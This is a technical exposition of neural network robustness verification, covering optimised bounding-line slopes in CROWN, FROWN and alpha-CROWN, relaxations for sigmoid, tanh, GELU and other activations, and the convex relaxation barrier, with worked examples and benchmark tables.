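CROWN computes two bounds for each hidden neuron and one for the margin, using the same set of lines for all of them. Lyu and colleagues call this self-consistency. Their Theorem 1 is the equivalence from the previous section, that CROWN with shared lines already matches the LP with one line per side. Any improvement therefore has to come from different lines. FROWN drops self-consistency and optimises a separate set of lines for each neuron it bounds.

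A variation on the example shows why this helps. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the outputs of the two unstable ReLUs, and suppose the next layer has three neurons with the inputs listed below. At radius 1, the true minimum of each input is 0. The table gives the lower bounds for three choices of slopes.

| Input to the neuron | Slopes $(0,0)$ | Slopes $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | Slopes $(1,1)$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
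| $h_1+h_2$ | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| $h_1+h_2-x_1$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| $h_1+h_2-2x_1$ | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Each neuron has a pair of slopes that gives its exact bound, but no single pair does this for all three neurons. Using a separate pair for each neuron makes all three bounds exact, and the program can then treat the neurons as stably active.

FROWN works through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, it adjusts the bounding lines in all earlier layers to maximise the lower limit, then runs a separate optimisation to minimise the upper limit. On layers with 2,048 neurons, Lyu and colleagues optimised the neurons in groups to save time. The certified radius on their MNIST ReLU networks was on average 5% to 35% larger than CROWN's, depending on the network and the norm.

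Their printed test for a radius still bounds the two classes' scores separately, which is looser than bounding the margin.

### How a tighter line can worsen the bound

Lyu and colleagues call one lower line tighter than another if it stays below the activation and lies strictly above the other throughout the interior of the neuron's interval. Theorem 2 shows that, with self-consistency, tighter lines give a final bound that is at least as tight. This is because, by Theorem 1, CROWN's bound is the minimum of an LP. Tighter lines shrink the set over which the LP minimises, so the minimum cannot fall.

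The claim fails without self-consistency. Suppose a ReLU first has the interval $[-3,1]$, with the upper line $0.25z + 0.75$. A separate calculation then proves that $z$ never falls below $-1$. The new upper line, $0.5z + 0.5$, is lower everywhere inside $[-1,1]$. But the backward pass from the output uses its own lines to replace $z$ with an expression in earlier neurons, and that expression can leave the interval proved by another pass. If it can reach 3, the new line allows an output of 2 and the old one only 1.5, so the more accurate interval makes the output bound worse. With self-consistency this can't happen, because the same lines that produced the interval also limit the expression.

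Theorem 3 shows that the bound never gets worse if the program keeps every slope and only lowers the intercepts of upper lines or raises those of lower lines, whether or not the calculations share their lines. This is because parallel lines never cross, so a line that is better inside the interval is also better outside it. The best intercept for a given slope is therefore the one at which the line just touches the activation, which leaves the slope as each line's only free parameter.

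FROWN narrows the search further by using only bounding lines for which no tighter line exists across the interval. For an unstable ReLU, this leaves the usual upper line and all the lower lines $\alpha z$. The lower lines all cross at the origin, so none is tighter than another across the interval. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't determine which one to use, so FROWN chooses one by optimisation. For sigmoid and tanh, the upper line can vary as well. For convenience, Lyu and colleagues restricted the search in this way, and they point out that a wider search could give better bounds. The restriction rules out the line $0.25z+0.75$ used in the example.

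They also prove that the optimisation is generally non-convex for networks with more than two layers, counting the output layer. With one hidden layer, the coefficients of the final linear function depend linearly on the slopes, so $g$ is concave, and gradient ascent with suitable step sizes reaches the best value. With two hidden layers, the slopes of one layer are multiplied by those of the next. For example, $g$ might contain the term $-|\alpha_1\alpha_2 - \tfrac14|$, which reaches its maximum of 0 at $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac14,1)$ but is about $-0.14$ halfway between them, at $(\tfrac58,\tfrac58)$. A concave function can't be lower between two maxima than at them, so this term is not concave. Gradient ascent may therefore stop short of the best slopes in a deep network, and the result can depend on the starting point, but the certificate is still valid.

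### Slopes as weights in a linear program

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) brought slope optimisation into exact verification. Branch and bound needs a lower bound for each case, and most earlier branch-and-bound verifiers solved an LP to get it. *Fast and Complete* replaced nearly all of those LPs with backward passes and optimised the slopes on a GPU. The method is now known as alpha-CROWN. The paper's published formula for the lower bound takes a minimum over $\alpha$, which would select the worst slopes. It should take a maximum, as the formula in *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does.

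A backward pass can replace an LP because the slopes are the LP's own dual variables in another form, as Salman and colleagues had shown. The triangle relaxation puts two lower constraints on an unstable ReLU, $h \ge z$ and $h \ge 0$. Multiplying the first by $\alpha$ and the second by $1-\alpha$ and adding them gives

$$h \ge \alpha z.$$

So the slope is the weight on one constraint relative to the other. Any weighting of an LP's constraints gives a lower bound on its minimum, and by duality the best weighting gives the minimum itself. Wang and colleagues prove this for the backward pass, which gives the same value as the LP if the pre-activation intervals stay fixed and the slopes are optimal.

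The network by Marzari and colleagues from the previous section confirms this. Only the slope $\alpha$ of neuron 2's lower line affects the network's lower bound, because neurons 1 and 3 take their upper lines and neuron 4 is stable. The bound is $-42 + 16.5\alpha$ for slopes up to $7/88$ (about 0.08) and $-38.5 - 27.5\alpha$ for larger ones. It is highest at $\alpha = 7/88$, where it equals the LP's value of $-40.69$. This slope is close to 0 and far from the 1 that the area rule picks.

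### Optimising the hidden intervals as well

With fixed intervals, alpha-CROWN could at best match the LP, but the intervals come from backward passes whose slopes can also be optimised. A better slope in an early layer can narrow the interval of a later neuron, which lowers that neuron's upper line and raises the bound on the margin. Xu and colleagues let the gradient flow through this whole chain, so that the hidden intervals and the output bound improve together. An LP solver can't do this because the triangle's upper constraint multiplies $z$ by $u/(u-l)$, so the problem is no longer linear if $l$ and $u$ become variables.

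In the worked example, the LP used limits from interval arithmetic for the second layer, $[-36, 28]$ for neuron 3 and $[0, 32]$ for neuron 4. A backward pass to neuron 3 with a slope of $7/24$ on neuron 2 reduces the upper limit from 28 to 24.5. Neuron 4's upper limit falls to 24.3 whatever slopes are used in its backward pass, and setting both slopes to 0 keeps its lower limit at 0, so the neuron remains stable. Neuron 3's upper line now has a slope of about 0.405 and an intercept of about 14.58. Re-optimising the output slopes gives a bound on $f$ of $-36.75$. The true minimum is $-33$, so optimising the hidden interval closes about half the gap left by the LP.

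The comparison depends on which LP one has in mind. An LP built on the new limits also gives $-36.75$. More generally, alpha-CROWN can't beat an LP whose intervals all come from LPs solved to optimality, layer by layer. No backward pass beats the LP on the same intervals, and narrower intervals never loosen an LP. Applying these two facts to each layer in turn proves the claim for the output. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) applies Ehlers's LP tightening in this way, from the input to the output. (Solving the same problems exactly, with integer variables, took more effort there than it saved later.)

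The full optimisation has a compact form. Let $\phi_k(v)$ be a proved lower bound on $v\cdot h^{(k)}$ over the ball, where $h^{(k)}$ holds the outputs of hidden layer $k$. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes alpha-CROWN as a recursion which, in the notation of the previous section, reads

$$\phi_k(v) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\; \phi_{k-1}\!\left((v\odot s)\,W^{(k)}\right) + (v\odot s)\cdot b^{(k)} + v\cdot t.$$

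The vectors $s$ and $t$ contain the slopes and intercepts of the chosen lines, and $s$ depends on $\alpha$. The recursion starts from the input with $\phi_0(v) = v\cdot x_0 - \epsilon\|v\|_q$. The recursion also gives the intervals: for a neuron in layer $k$ with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the lower limit is $\phi_{k-1}(w)+b$ and the upper limit is $-\phi_{k-1}(-w)+b$. Each $v$ has its own maximum, so each limit of each neuron has its own slopes. Finding every maximum exactly would reproduce the LP with all intervals solved.

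That requires a large number of slopes. Suppose a network has three hidden layers of 100 neurons, all unstable. Bounding a neuron in the second layer involves 100 slopes for each limit, and bounding one in the third involves 200. Together the hidden limits use 60,000 slopes, and the margin adds 300. Wang and colleagues share slopes among all the neurons of a layer, with one set for the lower limits and another for the upper limits, which reduces the hidden limits to 600 slopes and the total to 900. Xu and colleagues had earlier used the same 300 slopes for all the hidden limits and the margin. Sharing reduces the computation in each step but brings back the compromise from the table of three neurons, because one pair of slopes has to be used for all of them.

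### The algorithm step by step

The procedure for one radius and one rival class is as follows.

1. Bound every hidden neuron with interval arithmetic and mark the unstable ones. Stable neurons need no slope.
2. Run CROWN once and use its slopes as the starting point. Give each hidden layer's backward passes their own copy of the slopes, and give the pass from the margin another.
3. Starting with the second hidden layer, run backward passes to compute the limits of the unstable neurons. Keep a new limit only if it is tighter than the best one so far.
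4. Run a backward pass from the margin and compute $g$. If it is positive, stop: the ball is certified against this rival.
5. Differentiate $g$ with respect to all the slopes, including those used for hidden limits. Move each slope in the direction that raises $g$ and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Reduce the step size slightly and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, report the best value of $g$.

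Running step 3 only once, before the first round, keeps the hidden intervals fixed. The slopes of the final pass are then the only variables, and the best possible result is the LP's value on CROWN's intervals.

Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients when people train networks, also computes the derivatives in step 5, so the program requires no new mathematics beyond the backward pass. However, each round repeats that pass, and Le and colleagues put the extra computation for $T$ rounds at $T$ full backward passes. They describe DeepPoly as the same algorithm with $T=0$.

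The number of rounds varies. Xu and colleagues used 100 for the first bound on a problem and 10 for each case of the later branch and bound, stopping early if the bound became positive or no longer improved. Wang and colleagues used 20 rounds of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable. They set the initial step size to 0.1 and cut it by 2% each round.

There is a good case for recomputing the hidden limits in every round when computing a single certificate over the whole ball, since this is the only way to get a tighter bound than the LP on CROWN's intervals. Inside branch and bound, where the program bounds thousands of cases, Wang and colleagues found that this took too much computation for the networks they tested. They optimised the limits once at the start and afterwards updated only the limits of the neurons they split. On their harder problems, this still cut the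 average time to settle a problem, compared with leaving the hidden limits unoptimised, from 140 to 118 seconds on one CIFAR-10 network and from 91 to 78 on a wider one. On a third network, where problems took only about five seconds, it made the verifier slightly slower.

Optimising the slopes also helps with the search for the radius. For the margin at the end of the previous section, $\max(0,h-1) - 0.9h + 1.5$, CROWN fails at radii between about 2.67 and 3 but succeeds at larger ones. With a slope of 0.9 on the first term, $h$ cancels and the bound is 0.6, the true minimum, for every radius above 2, so these failures disappear. If the program found the best slopes for every limit, success at one radius would guarantee success at all smaller ones, because a smaller ball never has a looser LP. A fixed number of gradient steps does not guarantee this, but such failures should be rarer than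 with a rule that switches between 0 and 1.

### How current tools implement it

The algorithm leaves several choices to the programmer, and LeCates and Wu document theirs for Luna, their 2026 C++ implementation. Luna starts from CROWN's slopes and keeps separate sets of slopes for the output pass and for the passes that start at each hidden layer. It optimises the lower and upper output bounds in two runs, because the same lower line affects both bounds and the best slope usually differs between them. A robustness certificate needs only a lower bound on each margin, so one run is enough.

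Luna's objective contains only the output bounds, so the optimiser may widen a hidden interval if this raises the output bound, as in the earlier example where the old upper line did better. LeCates and Wu found that wider intervals can then make more neurons unstable and loosen the whole calculation. They considered adding a term that rewards narrow hidden intervals, but this aim can conflict with tightening the output bounds, and someone would have to choose the term's weight for each network.

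Luna prevents this by always using the tighter of the new limit and the best earlier one, as in step 3. In a naive implementation, whenever the program falls back on the old limit, the slopes behind the new one don't affect the result, so their gradient is zero and they stop improving. Luna therefore computes the gradient as if it had used the new limit. This method, called a straight-through estimator, changes only the direction of the search, so it can't affect soundness.

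With several rival classes, Luna maximises the sum of their lower bounds. A certificate needs every bound to be positive, but the sum can rise while the smallest bound falls, so it may be worth optimising the bound for a difficult rival class separately.

These details have a modest effect. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the Python library behind the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier, on eleven sets of problems from the 2025 verification competition. Both programs used 20 rounds and the same initial step size. On a graphics processor, Luna's output intervals were narrower on six sets, equal to the printed precision on four and very slightly wider on one. The largest difference was about 10%, and the others were below 4%. These figures are average interval widths, so they cannot be converted directly into certified radii.

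The alpha-beta-CROWN pipeline that Li and colleagues describe first runs an attack, then computes a single bound over the whole region. If that bound is too weak, it moves to branch and bound, reusing the hidden intervals already computed.

The idea has also spread beyond ReLUs. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, verify neural controllers together with the physical systems they steer. They enclose each nonlinear function of the system's state between piecewise linear surfaces, then bound those surfaces with single linear functions. As in Theorem 3, the slopes can be chosen freely, the program computes the best valid intercept for each choice, and gradient methods can optimise the slopes.

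### How much the optimised bounds gain

Xu and colleagues plotted the bound over 200 rounds on one problem. With the initial heuristic slopes, it was much looser than an LP built on the same intervals. It soon became tighter than that LP as the hidden intervals narrowed. A new LP built on the narrowed intervals was only slightly tighter than the optimised bound.

Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison on seven adversarially trained networks (trained on attacked images). They used 200 test images per network and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives verified accuracy in per cent, so one image is half a percentage point. The third column optimises the hidden intervals and the output together, and the last two use LPs with CROWN's intervals and the optimised intervals, respectively.

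| Network | CROWN | Optimised slopes | LP, CROWN intervals | LP, optimised intervals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
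| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |

The optimised slopes never do worse than the LP using CROWN's intervals, and they always match the LP using their own intervals. Optimising them took at most six seconds per image, while the LPs took between 22 seconds and 26 minutes. Looser intervals can cancel out the LP's advantage. With intervals from an older method by Wong and Kolter, the LP verified only 14.5% of images on CNN-B-Adv, fewer than CROWN without optimisation.

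The gains over CROWN vary widely. On the MNIST network, where the perturbation is large, optimisation raised verified accuracy from 1% to 14%. On the CIFAR-10 networks, it verified at most three more images out of 200. Even small improvements in a bound can make branch and bound much faster. When Xu and colleagues replaced the LPs in branch and bound with unoptimised backward passes, the average time on their easiest set of problems rose from 522 to 587 seconds, even though the program bounded many cases at once. Optimising the slopes cut the time to 12 seconds.

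Much of the remaining gap would persist even with better slopes. On the MNIST network, Wang and colleagues' attack failed to change the prediction for 76.5% of the images, while optimised slopes could verify only 14%. The LP on the optimised intervals verified no more images, so the main obstacle there is probably the triangle relaxation itself.

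## Choosing bounding lines for sigmoid, tanh and other curved activations

For an unstable ReLU, only the slope of the lower line can be optimised. A curved activation usually leaves more to optimise, because either line may have a free slope. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh has the same S shape between $-1$ and 1. Neither is straight over any interval, so no neuron is ever stable and the program must relax all of them, even in a tiny ball.

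Validity is also harder to check for curved activations. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a line that is valid at $l$, 0 and $u$ is valid everywhere between them. A line bounding a curve has to stay on the correct side of it at every point of the interval, which puts infinitely many constraints on the line's slope and intercept.

### When a tangent is valid and when the chord is best

The sigmoid and tanh are convex (bending upwards) below zero and concave (bending downwards) above it. A convex curve lies above all its tangents and below the chord that joins its two ends, and a concave curve does the opposite. There are therefore three cases, depending on whether the neuron's input range lies below zero, above zero or on both sides of it.

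- If the interval is entirely negative, the chord is the best upper line, since no valid upper line can be lower at both ends. The tangent at any point $d$ in $[l,u]$ is a valid lower line.
- If the interval is entirely positive, the roles swap. The chord is the lower line, and any tangent is a valid upper line.
- If the interval crosses zero, a tangent to the concave part may be a valid upper line, but it can cut through the curve near $l$. Let $l_d$ be the point whose tangent passes exactly through the left end, $(l, \sigma(l))$. Tangents at any $d$ from $l_d$ to $u$ are valid. If $l_d$ lies beyond $u$, no tangent works and the chord is best. The lower line follows the mirror image of this rule.

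Lyu and colleagues use these cases to get rid of the infinitely many constraints. Each permitted $d$ gives a line that is valid by construction,

$$\sigma'(d)\,(z-d) + \sigma(d),$$

so the program can search over $d$ by projected gradient ascent, as it does for ReLU slopes. The range depends on $l$ and $u$, so the program must recompute it whenever a better line in an earlier layer changes those limits. It finds $l_d$ numerically, and any rounding should go towards $u$, because a slightly larger $d$ is still valid and a slightly smaller one is not.

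### One sigmoid neuron

Suppose a neuron's input $z$ lies in $[-1,3]$ and the margin is

$$m(z) = 0.75 - \sigma(z) + 0.1z.$$

The sigmoid is too steep at the left end for the lower line to be a tangent. The tangent at $-1$ reaches 1.055 at $z=3$, where the sigmoid is only 0.953, so the lower line is the chord, with slope 0.171. For the upper line, $l_d$ is about 0.49, so any tangent point from 0.49 to 3 is valid. Only the upper line affects the lower bound on $m$, because the sigmoid has a negative coefficient in the margin.

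Several verifiers pick this line by a fixed rule. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), CROWN draws a tangent from the end of the interval when the interval crosses zero. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes two others. VeriNet takes the tangent at the midpoint to minimise the area between the line and the curve, since the area under a line is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint. DeepCert compares slopes and here takes the tangent parallel to the chord. The paper's own tool, NeWise, takes the tangent at the right end.

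| Choice of upper line | Tangent point $d$ | Slope | Lower bound on $m$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Through the left end (CROWN) | 0.49 | 0.236 | −0.162 |
| Smallest area (VeriNet) | 1.00 | 0.197 | −0.074 |
| Parallel to the chord (DeepCert) | 1.27 | 0.171 | −0.026 |
| Best $d$ for this margin | 2.06 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| At the right end (NeWise) | 3.00 | 0.045 | −0.122 |

All four fixed rules fail to certify the interval. The best tangent has slope 0.1, which cancels the $0.1z$ in the margin and gives the exact minimum. A search starting from $d=1$ finds this tangent easily. At $d=1$ the worst point is $z=3$, where increasing $d$ lowers the line. Moving to $d=2$ already raises the bound to 0.064.

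### Tightness for one neuron and for the whole network

The area and slope rules measure tightness one neuron at a time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested whether such rules predict the certified radius, using 20 trained sigmoid networks and 100 images for each. VeriNet's average radius was larger on 13 networks and DeepCert's on the other seven, but the two never differed by more than about 3%.

They propose judging all the lines together. In their definition, a set of lines is network-wise tightest if no other set gives any output a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound over the ball. Their example comes down to the margin

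$$m = 7\sigma(s) - \sigma(t), \qquad s = x_1+x_2, \quad t = x_1-x_2,$$

with both inputs in $[-1,1]$, so that $s$ and $t$ each lie in $[-2,2]$. The true minimum is 0.334, at $x = (-1,-1)$.

If both neurons use the lines of smallest area, the bound is $-0.075$ and the certificate fails. Tangents at the ends of the interval enclose a much larger area, yet they raise the bound to 0.164. (The paper's values are $-0.079$ and 0.177 because its coefficients were rounded first.) The best choice mixes the two rules and gives 0.307. At the worst input, $s$ is $-2$ and $t$ is 0. The lower line for $\sigma(s)$ should touch the curve at $-2$, because the area rule has an error of 0.055 there, which becomes 0.38 when multiplied by the coefficient 7. The upper line for $\sigma(t)$ should be as low as possible at 0, and the area rule achieves this.

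For parallel lines, *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) uses the vertical distance between them to bound how far the computed output range can exceed the true one. This connects a measure for single neurons to the output, but a bound on the error doesn't identify the best lines for a particular margin.

### Which cases have an exact solution

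With one hidden layer, the neurons' intervals do not depend on any bounding line. The problem is therefore concave, as it is for ReLU, and gradient search can reach the network-wise optimum. On a small convolutional MNIST network of this kind, Zhang, Wu and colleagues raised the average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius from 0.0437 with DeepCert to 0.0706. The search increased the time per image from 0.06 to 0.56 seconds.

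With more hidden layers, the slopes of different layers multiply one another, which also makes the ReLU problem non-convex. Curved activations add another dependence, because changing a line in an early layer also changes which tangents are valid in later layers. No known efficient method guarantees the optimum for such networks in general.

A fixed rule is optimal at any depth in the special case where every weight after the first layer is non-negative and each input's first-layer weights all have the same sign. All the neurons then rise or fall together as an input changes, so they all reach their minimum at one corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball and their maximum at the opposite corner. NeWise's lower lines touch the curve at $l$ and its upper lines touch it at $u$, so they introduce no error at those corners.

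This result is limited because plain interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of every score on such a network. The proof shows that each neuron's minimum is the weighted sum of the previous layer's minima, which is what interval arithmetic computes. The theorem also applies only to individual scores. A margin subtracts one score from another, which brings back negative coefficients, so the theorem does not guarantee the tightest bound on a margin.

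The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 251% in certified bounds. That figure is the increase in the standard deviation of the radii across images, from 0.0008 to 0.0027, on one MNIST tanh network with non-negative weights. The average radius on that network rose by 171%, from 0.0016 to 0.0044. The largest increase in average radius on any tanh network of this type was 208%. These gains are big, but they come from networks trained to satisfy the theorem's conditions.

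NeWise's results were mixed on ordinary networks, which have weights of both signs. Its average radius was 5% to 12% smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet on nine fully connected sigmoid networks. It was larger on all eleven convolutional networks, by about 35% on the deepest but by less than 7% on the rest. How well a fixed rule performs thus depends on the architecture, which is a reason to search for the lines when time allows. Lyu and colleagues, who search separately for each neuron, got their largest gains over CROWN on sigmoid networks.

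### Shifting a line until it is valid

To use the tangent search, someone has to work out the cases for each activation function. Many newer functions don't have a simple S shape. For example, GELU, which language models such as GPT and BERT use, multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. It dips below zero for negative inputs before rising.

In June 2026, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, presented a method called SLiR that avoids most of this work. It chooses the slope $a$ first, then shifts the line up just far enough to clear the function $f$:

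$$b(a) = \max_{l \le z \le u}\; \bigl(f(z) - az\bigr).$$

The line $az + b(a)$ is a valid upper bounding line for any slope $a$, and replacing the maximum in $b(a)$ with a minimum gives a valid lower one. The optimiser can therefore change the slope freely.

For some functions the maximum has a closed form. It must lie at an end of the interval or at a point where $f'(z) = a$. For the sigmoid, those points satisfy

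$$\sigma(z) = \tfrac12 \pm \sqrt{\tfrac14 - a}.$$

In the example with the interval $[-1,3]$ and a slope of 0.1, they are $z = \pm 2.06$, and only the positive one lies inside. The program evaluates $\sigma(z) - 0.1z$ at $-1$, 2.06 and 3, gets 0.369, 0.681 and 0.653, and sets the intercept to 0.681. This is the same line as the best tangent in the table. The calculation is similar for tanh, where the points are $\pm\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-a}$. (The main text of the paper prints arctan by mistake, but its appendix has the correct function.)

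For functions without a closed form, including GELU, SLiR builds an envelope of straight segments above and below the curve before the optimisation starts. To prove that a segment does not cross the curve, it uses a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how steep the function can be. This limits how far the function can rise or fall between two evaluated points, and SLiR evaluates more points where the remaining uncertainty matters most. During the search, it computes each shift against the envelope, which only requires checking the ends of the segments.

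Some slopes give valid bounds but are never the best choice. In the sigmoid example, any upper line steeper than 0.236 gives a looser bound across the interval than a line of slope 0.236 that starts from the same point at the left end. SLiR restricts the slopes to the range found on the convex hull of the function's graph. It keeps each slope in that range by optimising an unrestricted variable and passing it through a sigmoid. Both steps help the optimiser. On a network using the LogLog activation, $1-e^{-e^z}$, SLiR certified 32 of 100 images with both steps, 25 with a wider slope range and 24 when it optimised the slopes directly.

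### Splitting functions and checking samples

A more common way to handle an unfamiliar function is to split it into simpler ones. For instance, alpha-CROWN can treat Mish, $z\tanh(\ln(1+e^z))$, as a chain of elementary operations with known relaxations. But bounding the pieces separately ignores their shared input. LiSHT, $z\tanh(z)$, is never negative, yet multiplying the separate ranges $z \in [-1,1]$ and $\tanh(z) \in [-0.76,0.76]$ gives a lower bound of $-0.76$. Each piece also acts like an extra layer in the backward pass.

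Other methods estimate good lines from sampled points and then prove that they are valid. LinSyn uses a solver to prove each relaxation valid, so a new slope needs a new proof. LinSyn took 1,345 seconds for a single pass over 100 MNIST images with GELU. Repeating that for the 40 gradient steps in Kern and colleagues' experiment would take about 15 hours, compared with 1.6 hours for SLiR. They had to replace one of LinSyn's software libraries, which may have affected its speed. The example-guided method prepares templates in advance for whole groups of intervals. A template has to be valid for every interval in its group, so it can be loose for a particular one.

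Kern and colleagues compared the methods on convolutional MNIST networks with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255. The table gives the number of images certified out of 100. The numbers for alpha-CROWN and SLiR are after optimisation. The second column counts the images for which an attack failed, which is the most any sound method could certify. SOL is another sampling-based method, and LinSyn's results were within one image of SOL's. AtanSq is $\arctan(z)^2 - z$, and Swish is $z\sigma(z)$. A dash means the tool does not support the function.

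| Activation | Attack failed | alpha-CROWN | Example-guided | SOL | SLiR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AtanSq | 88 | 3 | 16 | – | 25 |
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 9 | 11 | – | 86 |
| LogLog | 85 | failed | – | 24 | 32 |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | 28 | – | 66 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 74 | 76 | 76 |

The abstract's claim of up to 7.8 times more verified properties matches the result for LiSHT, where SLiR certified 86 images and the example-guided method certified 11. SLiR's advantage is much smaller for activations that already have a good hand-designed relaxation, such as alpha-CROWN's for GELU. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons, SLiR and alpha-CROWN both certified 33 images, and on a tanh network of the same size SLiR certified 21 and alpha-CROWN 20. SLiR took 38% to 56% longer on these two networks. Its main benefit for common activations may be convenience,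 since it uses 154 lines of code to cover a set of functions for which alpha-CROWN needs 1,340.

Optimisation accounts for only part of the gain. On the GELU network, SLiR's initial lines, which minimise area, certified 72 images in 647 seconds. Optimising the slopes certified three more images and increased the total time to 5,794 seconds. Optimisation helped more on the LogLog network, where the number of certified images rose from 23 to 32.

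On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of 1/255, SLiR's lead over SOL, LinSyn and the example-guided method nearly disappeared. For each activation they supported, the number of images they certified was within two of SLiR's. Alpha-CROWN stayed well behind, certifying 1 image against SLiR's 20 for Mish, 5 against 23 for Swish and 3 against 16 for AtanSq. The gap was smaller for GELU, at 14 against 21, although the attack had failed on 60 images. No tool that supported LiSHT certified any images with that activation.

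## Adding constraints when better lines no longer help

If the pre-activation intervals are fixed, optimising the slopes can at best give the same bound as the LP built from triangle relaxations. To get a tighter bound from the same intervals, a method has to exclude combinations of neuron outputs that the triangles allow but the network never produces.

### Primal and dual methods share one optimum

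Salman and colleagues proved that this limit applies to many methods that look different from the LP. One such method, the Lagrangian dual, drops the equations that link each layer to the next and instead adds their violations, each scaled by a multiplier, to the objective. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so the method searches for the multipliers that give the highest bound.

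The dual can start from the relaxed network, with its triangles, or from the original network, with its exact ReLUs. Both versions have the same best value, which is also the minimum of the LP, even though the second doesn't relax any neuron.

Once Lagrange multipliers replace the constraints linking the layers, each neuron contributes a separate term that is linear in its input $z$ and output $h$, and the dual minimises that term over the neuron's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it. The convex hull of a ReLU's graph is the triangle, so keeping the exact ReLU gives the same bound as using the triangle.

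The theorems cover ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations. They assume that the bounding functions have limited steepness over the pre-activation intervals and that no two activations in a layer share an input. Salman and colleagues call the common optimum the convex relaxation barrier. Methods that treat several neurons together, or split the problem into cases, can give tighter bounds than this optimum.

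### How far the barrier lies from the truth

To measure the barrier, Salman and colleagues solved LPs to bound every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one LP for each rival class. This took about 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and more than 22 CPU-years. No method that relaxes each ReLU as a function of its pre-activation alone, including alpha-CROWN with perfect slopes, can give tighter bounds than these LPs.

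They compared $\ell_\infty$ radii on ten images per network. On a small, normally trained convolutional MNIST network, the average certified radius was 0.0150 with a fast backward pass and 0.0189 with the LPs, while the average attack radius was 0.0527. Across the normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the attack radii were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the LP radii. On CIFAR-10, the average attack radius was about 1.4 to 2.4 times the average LP radius.

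An attack radius can exceed the minimum adversarial distortion, so these ratios may overstate the looseness. A second experiment avoids this problem by including an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit. The table shows verified accuracy in per cent for three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column is the share of images that the network classified correctly and for which the exact solver found no adversarial example.

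| Training and perturbation size | Fast backward pass | All LPs solved | Exact solver | No adversarial example found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal, 0.03 | 24.15 | 34.30 | 51.33 | 79.57 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 28.66 | 38.41 | 65.63 | 83.75 |
| With a relaxed bound, 0.1 | 81.68 | 82.76 | 85.55 | 85.55 |

On the adversarially trained network, the exact solver certified 27 percentage points more images than the LPs. Those images are proved safe, so a better attack could not close this part of the gap. The solver ran out of time on many others, so there may be more safe images that the LPs fail to certify. On the network trained with a relaxed bound, the exact solver finished every image and the LPs were within three points of it. The barrier therefore matters most for networks not trained for certification.

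### What separate triangles lose

A two-neuron example shows where the looseness comes from. Let $x$ and $y$ lie in $[-1,1]$, and let

$$h_1 = \max(0,x+y), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,x-y).$$

The sum $h_1+h_2$ never exceeds 2. If both neurons are active, it equals $(x+y)+(x-y) = 2x$. If only one is active, the sum is that neuron's output, which is at most 2.

Both pre-activation intervals are $[-2,2]$, so the triangles have the upper lines

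$$h_1 \le \tfrac12(x+y)+1, \qquad h_2 \le \tfrac12(x-y)+1.$$

Adding the two triangle upper bounds gives $h_1+h_2 \le x+2$, which allows the sum to reach 3. At $(1,0)$, for example, each neuron outputs 1, but its triangle allows 1.5. If the margin is $2.5-h_1-h_2$, its true minimum is 0.5, but the LP's minimum is $-0.5$, so the certificate fails.

Better slopes can't help, because both neurons have negative coefficients and use their upper lines, which are fixed. Better intervals can't help either, since $[-2,2]$ is exact for both. However, a single extra constraint is enough:

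$$h_1+h_2 \le 1+x.$$

The constraint $h_1+h_2 \le 1+x$ is valid because $h_1+h_2$ is a convex function of $x$ and $y$. A convex function on a square cannot rise above a plane that matches it at all four corners. The sum is 2 at the two corners with $x=1$ and 0 at the two with $x=-1$, so it equals $1+x$ at all four. With this constraint, the LP's minimum rises to the true value of 0.5.

### Tighter inequalities for a single neuron

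In this example, it is also possible to recover the correct bound without a joint constraint. The triangle describes a ReLU as a function of one number, its pre-activation. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, instead describe it as a function of all the inputs that feed into it. For $h_1$, this gives two upper constraints,

$$h_1 \le 1+x, \qquad h_1 \le 1+y.$$

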